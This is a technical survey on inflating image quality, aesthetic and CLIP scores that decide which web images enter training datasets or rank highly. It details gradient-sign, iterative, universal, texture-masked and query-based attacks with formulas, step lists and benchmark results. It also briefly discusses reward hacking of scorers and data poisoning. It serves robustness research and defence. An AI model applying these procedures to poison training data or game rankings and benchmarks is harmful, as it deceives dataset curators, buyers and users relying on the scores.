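# Manipulating image quality scores to sway rankings and dataset filters

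## How quality scores decide which images are kept and shown

An image quality score is a model's numerical rating of an image's technical quality, aesthetic appeal or match with a caption. Developers of image generators collect billions of pictures from the web, too many to look at individually, so they use these scores as a quality filter, which keeps only images above a threshold or in a top fraction. Search services, shops and leaderboards can rank images by the same kind of score. Score inflation is a rise in the predicted score without a matching improvement in what people see. It can happen when an attacker alters an image, when the scorer's training data contains bad examples, or when a developer optimises the score too hard.

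### Four kinds of scorer

A no-reference quality model scores an image without comparing it to an undistorted original, as a full-reference metric does. Pictures from the web rarely come with such an original. The model learns from people's ratings. For *KonIQ-10k*, Hosu, Lin and colleagues (2019) selected 10,073 photographs from a public collection and asked crowd workers to rate each one from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), looking for noise, compression artifacts, blur, wrong exposure and similar faults. A quiz, hidden test questions and checks for odd answering patterns cut the number of workers from 2,302 to 1,459. Each photograph ended up with at least 120 ratings, and their rescaled average is its mean opinion score.

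The researchers then took a neural network already trained to recognise objects and gave it new final layers. In the simplest version, these layers output a single number, and training reduces the squared difference between that number and the mean opinion score. On photographs held back from training, the best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with people's ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. On another group's photographs, it reached 0.83. *Revisiting MLLM Based Image Quality Assessment* (2025) describes a later scorer, built on a multimodal language model, that reached about 0.95 on the KonIQ photographs.

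Such a model learns the average taste of one group of raters. Crowd workers in the KonIQ study tended to give lower scores to photographs with a blurred background, which professional photographers saw as an artistic effect. Scores also aren't always comparable across datasets. In *Unifying Image Quality Assessment Datasets*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 40 people rate 919 images from 23 datasets on a common scale. LIQE, a well-known model, ranked the images well within each of two datasets but consistently gave images from one lower scores than equally good images from the other.

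An aesthetic predictor aims at appeal and usually borrows most of its machinery from CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, an embedding, and turns a sentence into another list of the same length. Its training pulls the embeddings of matching pictures and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart. The predictor puts a small network on top of the image embedding. In the plainest case that network is one weighted sum:

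score = w · f(x) + b

Here f(x) is the CLIP embedding of image x. Training on human ratings sets only the weights w and the constant b, leaving CLIP unchanged. Any change to the image that moves its embedding in the direction of w therefore raises the score, even if a viewer would not notice it.

Developers vary this method. The aesthetic model in *WeLM-Image* (2026) learns from pairwise preferences, each a choice between two images. The pipeline in *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) compares an image's embedding with those of flattering phrases ("a beautiful high quality photograph") and unflattering ones, then converts the two average similarities into an aesthetic probability, so it needs no ratings. It keeps images whose aesthetic probability exceeds 0.05 and whose watermark probability, calculated the same way, is below 0.80.

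The CLIP score measures something else, the match between picture and caption. It is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings:

CLIP score = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

with u for the image and v for the caption. A picture can be ugly and score well if the caption describes it. The number also depends on which version of CLIP produced it: Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, report that the top 30% of one large pool begins at 0.281 under a smaller CLIP model and at 0.243 under a larger one.

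A multimodal judge is a language model that takes images as input and rates them when asked. To turn the judge's text output into a number, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Intern Lumina U2*, asked Qwen3-VL to pick one of four score bands (0–25, 26–50, 51–75, 76–100). They gave each band a two-letter code because the model is biased toward particular digits, then averaged the bands' values, weighted by the probability of each code. Suppose the judge gives the bands probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and each band counts at its midpoint. The score is then 0.1 × 38 + 0.6 × 63 + 0.3 × 88 = 68. A manipulator can raise an image's score by shifting these probabilities, even if the judge still picks the same band.

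### From a score to a decision

A quality score affects which images are kept or shown only when someone applies a rule to it. The usual rules are to keep images that pass a fixed threshold, keep a top fraction, or sort images by score. The table below lists five invented images, each with a mean human rating and an aesthetic predictor's score, both out of 10.

| Image | People's rating | Model's score | Threshold of 5.0 | Top 40% | Place in sorted list |
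|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 6.4 | kept | kept | 2 |
| B | 7.2 | 6.8 | kept | kept | 1 |
| C | 6.0 | 5.6 | kept | dropped | 3 |
| D | 4.9 | 4.7 | dropped | dropped | 5 |
| E | 3.5 | 5.1 | kept | dropped | 4 |

Someone who wants to promote image D can get it over the fixed threshold by raising its score by 0.3, which doesn't affect any other image. The top 40% has room for only two images, so D must gain more than 1.7 to overtake A, and A then drops out. To reach the top of the sorted list, D must gain more than 2.1, and every image it passes moves down one place.

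Keeping the top fraction of a large pool works much like applying a fixed score threshold. One image among billions hardly changes the cut-off, so anyone who knows roughly where it lies knows roughly what score an image needs.

The table also serves to define rank correlation, which expresses how well two orderings agree on a scale from -1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Spearman's coefficient, the usual choice, is

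ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of images and d is the difference between an image's two ranks. People rank the five images 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, and ρ is 0.8. If a manipulator pushes D's score up to 6.6, D moves to second place, the squared differences add up to 10 and ρ falls to 0.5.

A single inflated score noticeably lowers the correlation coefficient when there are only five images, but it would barely change the coefficient across KonIQ's 2,015 test photographs. A correlation of 0.92 or 0.95 on ordinary photographs is good evidence that a model ranks ordinary photographs well, but hardly any evidence of how it will score a picture made to fool it.

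### Curation pipelines

LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, set the pattern for aesthetic filtering in 2022. Its raw material was LAION-5B, a collection of links to web images together with their alt text, the description of an image in a page's code. For the English part LAION had already discarded every pair with a CLIP score below 0.28. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, then describes these steps:

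1. Train a first linear predictor on 5,000 AI-generated images that volunteers had rated, answering the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?"
2. Train a second predictor on more ratings: 176,000 of generated images, 15,000 of logos, and a collection of 250,000 photographs from an online photography contest.
3. Choose among candidate networks by eye. Some larger ones had slightly lower prediction error, but Schuhmann preferred the ranking that the linear model produced.
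4. Score the 2.37 billion images with English captions and cut the list at several thresholds.

About 1.2 billion images, roughly half of the total, scored 4.5 or more. 600 million scored 5 or more, 12 million scored 6 or more, and only about 625,000, or one in 3,800 of all the images, scored 6.5 or more. An image whose score rises from 5 to 6 passes 98% of the images in the 5-or-more subset, which was used to train Stable Diffusion V1.

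Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the predictor in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* and found strong cultural preferences in its scores. They note that researchers commonly treat 6.5 as the mark of a high-quality image and use the predictor to evaluate generated images as well as to select real ones. In *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*, Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025) kept images that scored above 4.73 and set fixed limits on brightness and on the area that text covers. All their filters together reduced 39.1 million images to 19.1 million.

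Commercial developers tend to chain several models. The company HiDream.ai describes such a chain in *HiDream-I1* (2025), a report on an image generator with 17 billion parameters. It begins with web images and licensed pictures and removes near-duplicates: software groups the images into 16,000 clusters by visual similarity and searches for copies within each cluster, which takes out about 20% of the collection. The filters follow:

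- A safety classifier removes images that it flags as inappropriate.
- An aesthetic predictor from LAION removes images below a set score.
- A detector removes images with conspicuous watermarks.
- TOPIQ, a technical quality model, removes images with low scores.
- A compression test saves each image as a JPEG and removes those that need unusually few bytes per pixel, often a sign of poor detail or heavy earlier compression.

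A language model then writes new captions for the images that pass the filters. The successor pipeline in *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) keeps the same kinds of filter and adds a multimodal model that checks whether before-and-after pairs for image editing make sense. Because an image has to pass every filter, a manipulator who raises its aesthetic score gains nothing if the same change makes it fail the TOPIQ filter. However, HiDream.ai took its safety, aesthetic and watermark models from LAION's public releases, so an outsider can download them and test altered images on them, although the company does not give its cut-off values.

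Yu and colleagues described their filtering rules in October 2026. After checks on file validity, size and duplicates, Qwen3-VL scores each image for aesthetics, image quality, structural richness and prompt following. The pipeline first discards images in which required text is missing or illegible, then those with a prompt-following score below 60. It keeps the top 70% of the remainder by aesthetic score, which puts the cut-off at about 74. Among the English-captioned photographs, the text rule removed 4.33 million images and the prompt-following rule removed 4.75 million. After all three rules, 10.51 million remained, or 46% of the total, compared with 45% of the Chinese-captioned photographs. Qwen3-VL produces both the prompt-following and the aesthetic scores, so a weakness in the model would affect both rules.

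Some developers use scores to group images for training, not only to accept or reject them. In *Nucleus-Image* (2026), an aesthetic score helps sort real photographs into quality tiers, and each image then goes into a slice of the data based on its tier, its resolution and how well it matches its caption. WeLM-Image's developers use their continuous score to build training mixtures with different requirements for quality and coverage. An inflated score could therefore change how often an image is used in training, even if the image would have been included anyway.

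Stricter filtering does not always help. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS-Image Technical Report*, filtered a collection that had already gone through some cleaning, using size, brightness, saturation, watermarks and an automatic "natural score". The filter kept 43% of 1.18 billion records. A small generator did worse on two of three benchmarks when trained on the filtered set than when trained on the full set, and its score for rendering text was 0.12 instead of 0.52. The team dropped the filter. The comparison used an early model and one training run per dataset, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it shows that passing a filter is not the same as being useful for training.

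### Who might inflate a score, and with what access

How someone can manipulate a scorer depends on what they know about it. White-box access means knowing the model's parameters and gradients. The gradients show how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel. Black-box access means seeing at most the model's outputs, which may be exact scores or only whether an image got through. Someone without white-box access can still compute a change on a public model and hope it also works on the real scorer, an effect researchers call transfer.

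An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to change a model's output. To keep comparisons fair, researchers fix a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change they allow to any pixel value. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, then |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each one change by at most 8. Real manipulators don't have to follow this research convention, and they can exceed the budget by cropping, recolouring or adding a border without making the image look suspicious.

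Uploaders control their own pictures and often the accompanying text. They may want attention for their work, or for a message that a service would otherwise rank low. They usually have black-box access to the scoring model at best.

Sellers have the clearest motive to manipulate quality scores, since a higher ranking can mean more sales. They already shape the alt text paired with their images, and the CLIP score depends on that text. Hong and colleagues point out that search engines rely largely on alt text to interpret images, so many sites write it for search visibility rather than accuracy. Shops' images also end up in training sets without the shops trying to put them there. Taylor and colleagues found that e-commerce sites, stock-image sites and web hosts were among the main sources of the LAION images that scored 4.5 or more. Shops and search engines mostly don't disclose how much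 weight they give to visual quality in their rankings.

A benchmark entrant wants a high ranking for a model rather than for a single image. HiDream-I1's developers, for instance, report results on a benchmark that scores generated images with HPSv2.1, a learned model of human preference. This is a normal way to report progress, but an entrant who can download the scoring model has white-box access to it and could tune a generator to its quirks.

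A data vendor paid for each image that passes a buyer's filter would profit from a higher pass rate. The vendor would have black-box access to the filter through the buyer's acceptances and rejections, and white-box access if the buyer uses a public model.

Attackers can poison training data in two ways. They can place harmful examples in an image generator's dataset, but those examples must first pass the quality filter. Or they can corrupt the scorer by planting bad ratings or bad images in the data it learns from. The second method may take fewer people than one would expect. According to Taylor and colleagues, 50 volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings for the generated images behind the LAION predictor, and only 18 people rated the logos. There is no sign that any of these raters acted in bad faith.

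Developers who mean no harm also belong on the list, and they have the best access. A team that trains a generator to earn high aesthetic scores, or adjusts its filters until a benchmark number goes up, is optimizing against the scorer just as an attacker would. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises while the quality it stands for stagnates or falls. The team isn't hiding anything, and it may be the last to notice the problem because it is relying on the score that has become misleading.

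## Raising a score with full access to the model

With white-box access, raising a score is mostly calculation. The software used to train neural networks can also compute the score's gradient with respect to every pixel value in an image, and anyone with a graphics card can run it on public models such as the LAION aesthetic predictor and TOPIQ. People without white-box access have to estimate the gradient from repeated queries, as *Exploring Vulnerabilities of No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did, or use gradients from other models, as *SEGA* (2025) does.

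### The best single step

Let S(x) be the score of image x, and let g be the gradient, a list with one number gᵢ for each pixel value. For a small change d, the new score is approximately

S(x + d) ≈ S(x) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + g_N d_N

Each term depends on one pixel value only, so a manipulator can choose each dᵢ separately. The perturbation budget allows anything between −ε and ε. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. In both cases the pixel value adds ε|gᵢ| to the score. The best step and its gain are therefore

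d = ε · sign(g)

gain ≈ ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_N|)

The budget applies to each pixel value separately, so changing one value less doesn't let another change more. A pixel value with a weak gradient therefore moves as far as one with a strong gradient.

In an invented example, a 224 × 224 image with three colour channels has 150,528 pixel values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose the model scores images from 0 to 100 and every gradient has a size of 0.01 points, so that moving one value from 0 to 1 would change the score by 0.01 points. With ε = 4/255, each value contributes only about 0.00016 points, but together they contribute 150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255, or about 23.6 points, which would raise an image's score from 50 to about 74.

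If every pixel value instead changes by the same amount but with a random sign, most contributions cancel out, and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of values. Here √150,528 is about 388, so the score typically moves by 388 × 0.00016, or about 0.06 points. Choosing the signs deliberately raises the score by nearly 400 times that amount, although the noise is equally faint in both images. A model can therefore be steady under camera noise and still be easy to manipulate, so testing it with random noise is a poor guide to how it will behave under attack.

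Real gradients vary from pixel to pixel, and the approximation holds only near the original image, so the formula gives an estimate. It still shows that a defender would want to shrink the overall size of the gradient. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models*, train models with a penalty on that size.

The same calculation works for the linear aesthetic predictor, whose score is w · f(x) + b. The score's gradient is Jᵀw. The vector w comes from the small network on top of CLIP, and the matrix J contains the rate at which each number in the CLIP embedding f(x) changes with each pixel value.

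Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published this step in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They used it to fool image classifiers, where an attack succeeds if the label changes. A quality score has no such threshold, so researchers measure how far an attack moves it.

### Repeated steps and universal perturbations

The gradient is reliable only close to the image for which the attacker calculated it. A big step can carry the image to a place where the score has already turned downward. The usual remedy is to take several smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one:

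xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇S(xₜ)))

Here α is the size of each small step, and Clip moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the edge of the budget. With ε = 4/255 and α = 1/255, a pixel value needs at least four steps to reach the edge and can change direction on the way. One variant starts at a random point inside the budget. Another uses momentum, adding part of the earlier gradients to the current one so that the direction varies less between steps.

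Taking repeated steps instead of one can make a large difference. Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, tried both on 15 models. The single step lowered the average scores of HyperIQA and Linearity, but repeated steps raised the average score of all 15 models.

Both versions need a new gradient for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker computes once and can then add to any picture. It tends to be weaker because it can exploit only the sensitivities that images share. If ḡ is the gradient averaged over many images, the first-order formula gives an average gain of ḡ · d for a fixed change d, and the best choice of d is ε · sign(ḡ). If the gradient for a pixel value is +0.01 in half of the images and −0.01 in the other half, its average is zero, and changing that value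 adds nothing to the average gain.

Antsiferova and colleagues made universal perturbations in three ways. They averaged the single-step changes for a set of training images, optimised one pattern directly on batches of images, and trained a second network to turn random noise into a pattern. A later method, FACPA, uses a network to adapt the pattern to each picture. According to *Robustness as Architecture* (2025), this raises the success rate and leaves the image looking better. Universal patterns are particularly convenient for a data vendor or a seller with a large catalogue, since someone with white-box access can compute one and share it with people who have none.

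### Hiding the change in texture

Noise that is hard to see in foliage or gravel can be obvious in a clear sky. Jari Korhonen and Junyong You exploited this in 2022 by multiplying the gradient by a map of local activity. They built the map with Sobel filters, which respond to abrupt horizontal and vertical changes in brightness, so the perturbation ends up around edges and in textured areas.

Hiding the change reduces the gain in score. If mᵢ is the map's value at a pixel, between 0 and 1, the first-order gain falls to ε · Σ mᵢ|gᵢ|. In the invented example, a map that left 30% of the pixel values free to change and blocked the rest would reduce the gain from 23.6 points to about 7.

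In 2022, Weixia Zhang and colleagues used a full-reference metric to penalise visible differences during the attack, and asked people to find the strength at which the change was only just noticeable. This gives better evidence that the change is invisible than a pixel limit does, but it needs human viewers for each image.

Video adds the problems of speed and flicker. Someone who cheats in a benchmark for video compression cannot spend seconds on every frame if the benchmark also measures speed, and noise that changes from frame to frame is easy to see. Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2024), in *IOI*, designed an attack for this case that needs one gradient per frame:

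1. Take a single FGSM step on the frame.
2. Split the original frame and the altered one into frequency components. Keep the strongest components, which carry most of the content, from the original.
3. Calculate a weight for every pixel from the local variation in brightness relative to the local average. Set the smallest weights to zero, so that smooth areas stay untouched.
4. Add the remaining, mostly fine-grained part of the perturbation to the original frame in proportion to the weights.

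The modified frame is I + w · H(ε · sign(g)), where I is the original frame, w is the map of weights and H removes the part of the perturbation that falls on the protected components. In the video tests, the protected share was 5%. A larger share makes the change harder to see but reduces the gain in score.

To compare the visual quality of attacks fairly, Shumitskaya and colleagues limited each one to a single gradient calculation and adjusted the strength of the others until they raised scores as much as IOI, the team's own attack. They tested 1,000 images on three quality models and 12 short videos on one. In a crowdsourced comparison with 685 people, IOI's videos looked better than those from earlier attacks. Shumitskaya and colleagues argue that white-box access is realistic here because benchmarks usually publish their scoring models so that others can reproduce the results.

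### Fifteen models under nine attacks

The benchmark by Antsiferova and colleagues, presented at AAAI 2024, was the first broad comparison of no-reference models under attack. It tested 13 image models and two video models against nine attacks: four versions of FGSM, three kinds of universal perturbation, Korhonen and You's texture method, and a method that raises the score while holding the average squared pixel difference fixed. The calculations took about 2,000 GPU hours.

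The models use different scales, so the researchers first rescaled each model's scores for unaltered images to run from 0 to 1. They then mapped all the models onto a common distribution. With xᵢ as an original image, x′ᵢ as its attacked version and n as the number of images, the average gain is

absolute gain = (1/n) Σ (S(x′ᵢ) − S(xᵢ))

The relative gain divides each difference by S(xᵢ) + 1, where the added 1 prevents division by values near zero. A third measure, the robustness score, compares the movement with the room that the score had to move:

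R = (1/n) Σ log₁₀( max{1 − S(x′ᵢ), S(xᵢ)} / |S(x′ᵢ) − S(xᵢ)| )

If an attack raises an image's score from 0.50 to 0.51, the fraction is 0.50/0.01 = 50 and R is 1.7. If it raises the score to 0.60, the fraction is 5 and R is 0.7. R is negative if the score moves further than the formula allows for.

The table gives results for 11 of the 15 models. Its last column shows the energy distance for the basic repeated-step attack only. This measure compares the whole distribution of scores before and after the attack, and zero means no shift.

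| Model | Average gain, all attacks | Robustness score, all attacks | Shift under repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.104 | 0.99 | 1.40 |
| NIMA | 0.170 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| RankIQA | 0.184 | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| MetaIQA | 0.241 | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.256 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| MDTVSFA | 0.279 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| KonCept512 | 0.328 | 0.58 | 1.25 |
| TReS | 0.433 | 0.32 | 1.22 |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | 0.521 | 0.45 | 1.19 |
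| Linearity | 0.683 | 0.27 | 1.28 |
| FPR | 2.591 | −0.23 | 3.34 |

FPR estimates the features of a perfect version of an image and compares the image's actual features with them. Its average gain was more than two and a half times the whole range of its scores for unaltered images, enough to clear any threshold based on ordinary images. KonCept512, which Hosu and colleagues trained on KonIQ-10k, had the median gain of the 15 models, about a third of the scale, despite its strong rank correlation with human ratings on ordinary photographs.

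Antsiferova and colleagues recommend MANIQA, MetaIQA, NIMA, RankIQA and MDTVSFA as safer choices, and observe that the more robust models tend to crop or resize their input. The recommendation of MANIQA needs some care, because its low average gain is due in good part to the universal perturbations, which on the whole lowered its scores. Under plain repeated steps, only three of the 15 models shifted more than MANIQA. CLIP-IQA shifted least, though its average gain was middling. A manipulator with full access will pick whichever attack works best on the model, so an average over nine attacks can make a model look safer than it is.

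The benchmark has since grown. The project's website, run by a Moscow university group, now lists more than 40 models and metrics, including full-reference ones, but still nine attacks (MSU, 2023). The latest update in its news list added 23 metrics in September 2024. Some of the same researchers later studied defences in *Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin et al., 2025).

### FM-GOAT: staying within several limits at once

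A limit on pixel values is easy to enforce but matches human vision poorly. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of No-Reference Image and Video Quality Assessment Models* (Abud, Lavrushkin and Vatolin, June 2025) replaces this limit with several measures of visible difference in its Frequency-Masked Gradient Orthogonalization Attack (FM-GOAT). The attack uses the squared pixel difference and two full-reference metrics, SSIM and LPIPS. SSIM compares local structure, and LPIPS compares the images' features inside a neural network. Identical images score 1 on SSIM and 0 on LPIPS.

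Every step requires the gradient of the quality score, g, and the gradient of each visibility measure. The attack then removes from g whatever would also increase visibility. Suppose that an image had only two pixel values, that the score's gradient was (3, 1) and that the gradient of visible difference was (0, 2). Moving along the second value would raise the score slightly but would also make the change more visible. The corrected direction is (3, 0). With several measures, the researchers first turn their gradients into mutually perpendicular directions b₁, b₂, … and then subtract each one's share:

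g′ = g − Σ ((g · bₖ) / (bₖ · bₖ)) bₖ

The correction has little downside in practice. On the Linearity model, the corrected gradient kept 70% to 90% of its original length. An image has so many pixel values that ruling out three directions leaves plenty of others.

A mask then confines the change to edges and texture. The researchers calculate it once, from the fine detail of the original image at three scales, so the attack cannot add texture and then use it to hide further changes. The attack stops after the set number of steps, or earlier if the next step would exceed one of the limits.

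In a test on the Linearity model, 15 steps without the mask or the gradient correction raised the score by 98% of the model's range, but SSIM fell to 0.846. With the mask alone, SSIM was 0.996 and the gain was 38%. Adding the correction for all three measures raised SSIM to 0.998 and cut LPIPS by more than half, while the gain fell to 33%. Most of the original gain therefore depended on changes in smooth areas, where viewers would probably have noticed them.

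The main experiment covered seven models and 1,000 images. For each image, the researchers chose the greatest attack strength within a limit on visible difference. The table shows the average gain as a percentage of each model's range under three separate limits. DISTS is another full-reference metric based on a neural network. The last column gives the rank correlation between a model's scores before and after the attack, under the SSIM limit.

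| Model | SSIM at least 0.99 | LPIPS at most 0.01 | DISTS at most 0.01 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TReS | 65.0 | 58.3 | 30.1 | 0.56 |
| Linearity | 39.8 | 40.0 | 21.4 | 0.60 |
| CLIPIQA+ | 32.0 | 32.1 | 30.2 | 0.39 |
| HyperIQA | 29.1 | 28.0 | 17.9 | 0.55 |
| TOPIQ | 24.8 | 25.5 | 18.6 | 0.70 |
| MDTVSFA | 14.9 | 14.8 | 11.2 | 0.35 |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | 14.6 | 12.9 | 6.7 | 0.46 |

Even the smallest gain under the SSIM limit would add about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. In the previous section's invented table, that would move image D past the fixed threshold but not into the top 40%. Images with low initial scores tended to gain more, so averages understate the risk for the pictures that a filter is meant to remove.

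MDTVSFA had one of the smallest gains but the worst rank correlation. If someone attacked every image in a pool, MDTVSFA's scores would rise modestly, but the order of the images would be badly scrambled. TOPIQ's scores rose more, but its order changed less. The size of the gain matters most when images have to pass a fixed threshold, while the change in order matters more in a ranking where everyone cheats.

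PaQ-2-PiQ ranked best in this experiment but among the weaker models in the AAAI benchmark. This experiment's tighter limits on visible change probably explain part of the difference. Antsiferova and colleagues found that PaQ-2-PiQ became vulnerable faster than most other models as they allowed more damage to the image, and many of their attacks did far more damage than an SSIM limit of 0.99 permits. The two studies also rescale scores differently. A model's ranking depends heavily on the attack and the permitted damage, so a buyer would benefit from testing different attacks and damage limits.

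At equal gain, FM-GOAT's changes were less visible, as measured by SSIM, than those of Korhonen and You's method on 82% to 98% of images, depending on the model. But FM-GOAT uses SSIM and LPIPS as constraints, which gives it an advantage when attacks are compared on those metrics. On DISTS, which it does not use, the range was 39% to 80%. Zhang's attack, which does optimise DISTS, beat FM-GOAT on that metric for all seven models. An attacker who optimises a measure of visible difference may improve the measured result without making the changes less visible.

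A study with human viewers avoids this problem. Abud and colleagues attacked TOPIQ on 35 photographs and collected more than 5,900 judgements from over 350 people, who could switch between two attacked versions of a photograph and chose the less distorted one. FM-GOAT's images did best, closely followed by those from Korhonen and You's method, which also hides changes in texture. The study only ranks the attacks against one another, so it does not show that viewers would miss the changes.

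The attack is fast. On a consumer graphics card, ten steps took 0.3 to 0.9 seconds, depending on the model. At the slower rate, one card could process about 100,000 images a day. Full-length video takes longer, and shortcuts weaken the attack. On MDTVSFA, attacking every frame gained 18% at 1.7 seconds per frame, while attacking every twelfth frame and filling in the rest gained 6% at 0.6 seconds per frame.

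### Early evidence on aesthetic predictors

Most of these experiments concern technical quality. There is less evidence on aesthetic predictors, and it is older. Neither the AAAI benchmark nor the FM-GOAT study tested the LAION predictor. Murray and Gordo (2017), in *A deep architecture for unified aesthetic prediction*, came across the weakness while trying to understand their own model. They had trained it to predict the full distribution of a picture's ratings, using the AVA dataset of about 250,000 pictures from a website where photography enthusiasts rate one another's work from 1 to 10.

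Murray and Gordo gave each test image a slightly better or worse target distribution of ratings, then adjusted the pixels by gradient descent to move the model's prediction towards it. On most images they could raise the average predicted rating by up to a point, sometimes more, with changes they describe as visually imperceptible. Lowering a rating was easier and took fewer steps. The changes were strongest in areas in focus, foreground objects and faces, but background pixels changed too.

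One point is about twice the model's typical error of 0.53 in predicting people's average rating. A one-point gain would move an image far up the LAION predictor's ranking, but the two models differ, so this result does not directly show how much the LAION predictor's scores could be raised. The 2017 test also had no fixed perturbation budget and no study with viewers, so it is good evidence that the weakness existed but not of how severe it was.

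Linardos, Little and McGuinness (2019), in *MediaEval 2019*, found a different fault in NIMA, an aesthetic predictor also trained on AVA. They were competing in a task that asked for photographs that a scene classifier would misclassify but that remained attractive, as scored by NIMA. They tested NIMA by adding FGSM noise to 100 images with ε = 0.15, or about 38 of the 255 brightness levels. The noise ruined the pictures' appeal, but the average NIMA score fell only from 4.26 to 3.98.

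The researchers had computed this noise to attack the scene classifier, not to raise the NIMA score. The NIMA score barely reflected damage that any viewer would see. Linardos and colleagues suggest that training on photographers' pictures teaches a model about composition but does little to teach it about noise.

This changes how to interpret NIMA's good result in the AAAI benchmark. If a model responds weakly to fine-grained changes, an attacker can't easily use them to raise its scores, but the model will also miss fine-grained damage. A model that gave every image a 5 would be impossible to manipulate and useless as a filter. Robustness figures therefore need to be read alongside the model's accuracy, including on visibly damaged pictures.

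Linardos and colleagues also combined the two models' gradients, steering the noise away from directions that would lower the NIMA score. At ε = 0.05, the classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 46%, while the average NIMA score fell only from 4.64 to 4.54. Combining a tilt-shift filter, which blurs the background and strengthens the foreground, with weaker noise confined to less noticeable areas raised the average to 4.75, above that of the untouched photographs. The team reported no human ratings for these pictures, so some of that rise may reflect a real improvement.

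## Raising a score without access to the model

A manipulator who can't see inside the scorer can't calculate its gradient, which would show which way to move each pixel value. They can instead query the scorer repeatedly and keep the changes that help, or compute a change on public models and hope it also works on the scorer. Someone with access to the scorer's training data can also poison that data with a pattern, so that adding the pattern to an image later shifts its score.

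### Querying the scorer

Adding random noise barely works as a way to raise a score. Yang and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of about 38 out of 255 brightness levels. In 500 trials, it made an image classifier choose a wrong label 92.6% of the time, but the same kind of noise moved HyperIQA's scores by an average of only 2.09 points out of 100.

A classifier is wrong as soon as any other label scores higher than the right one, so changing the image in almost any direction may be enough to cause an error, whereas the effects of random noise on a quality score mostly cancel out. As with NIMA, this stability isn't a strength, because noise that strong is easy to see and should lower the score.

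Query attacks also begin with random changes, but the attacker checks the score after each one. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks Against Image Quality Assessment Models*, used a simple version:

1. Add +3/255 or −3/255 to every pixel value at random and ask for the score.
2. Choose two to eight squares at random positions, depending on the model, and fill them with new random changes of the same size.
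3. Ask for the score again. Keep the new squares if it moved in the desired direction, and otherwise go back to the previous version.
4. Repeat up to 10,000 times, halving the area of the squares at nine points along the way.

On a 224 × 224 image, the squares typically shrink from about 45 pixels wide to about 2, so the search sets the broad pattern before the details.

In the researchers' most striking example, a photograph's score rose from 3.44 to 9.72 out of 10, 96% of the possible rise. Across four models and three datasets, the attack averaged between 18% and 49% of the largest possible change. With a perturbation budget of 1/255 instead of 3/255, it averaged 7% to 19%. These averages include both increases and decreases, because the attack lowers scores in the upper half of the scale and raises the rest.

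Yang and colleagues' attack relies less on chance. It extracts fine texture from an unrelated high-quality photograph by subtracting a blurred copy of that photograph, then adds the texture to the edges and eye-catching areas of the target image. It limits the change at each pixel using a model of the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change people can see there.

The attacker then sets a series of score boundaries, the first 1% of the way to the end of the scale. After crossing one boundary with as small a change as possible, the attacker moves on to the next. The attacker moves the next boundary closer if 200 attempts fail, and further away if crossing is easy. The procedure stops at 8,000 queries per image.

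This attack was most effective on CLIVE, a collection of 1,162 photographs with natural faults. The rank correlation between people's ratings and the model's scores fell from 0.81 to 0.11 for DBCNN, another no-reference quality model, and from 0.85 to 0.41 for HyperIQA. On LIVE, a dataset of artificially damaged images, HyperIQA's correlation fell only from 0.98 to 0.83.

An attack that borrows texture needs far fewer queries. For comparison, Yang and colleagues adapted a classic attack that changes one colour value of one pixel at a time. With 8,000 queries, it can try at most about 5% of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 image. This attack lowered DBCNN's correlation on LIVE to 0.77 with 8,000 queries and 0.71 with 20,000, while the texture attack lowered it to 0.40 with 8,000.

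Most of these results come from pushing low scores up and high scores down at the same time. Someone promoting their own pictures only needs the first half. Yang and colleagues also ran a version that tried to raise every score, again with DBCNN on LIVE:

| | Average gap between scores and people's ratings | Rank correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 9.8 | 0.95 |
| Raising every score | 20.5 | 0.88 |
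| Raising low scores, lowering high ones | 20.9 | 0.40 |

For the gap to grow from 9.8 to 20.5 points, the scores must have moved by at least 10.7 points on average, enough to push many images over a fixed threshold. The order hardly changed because most images moved up together, so a drop in rank correlation is a poor measure of how well an attack inflates scores. If an uploader raised the scores of only a few images in a large pool, those images would still overtake many of the others.

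### Computing the change on other models

Sending thousands of nearly identical queries takes time and may look suspicious. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) gives stealth and cost as reasons to prefer developing an attack on a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target, and then transferring it.

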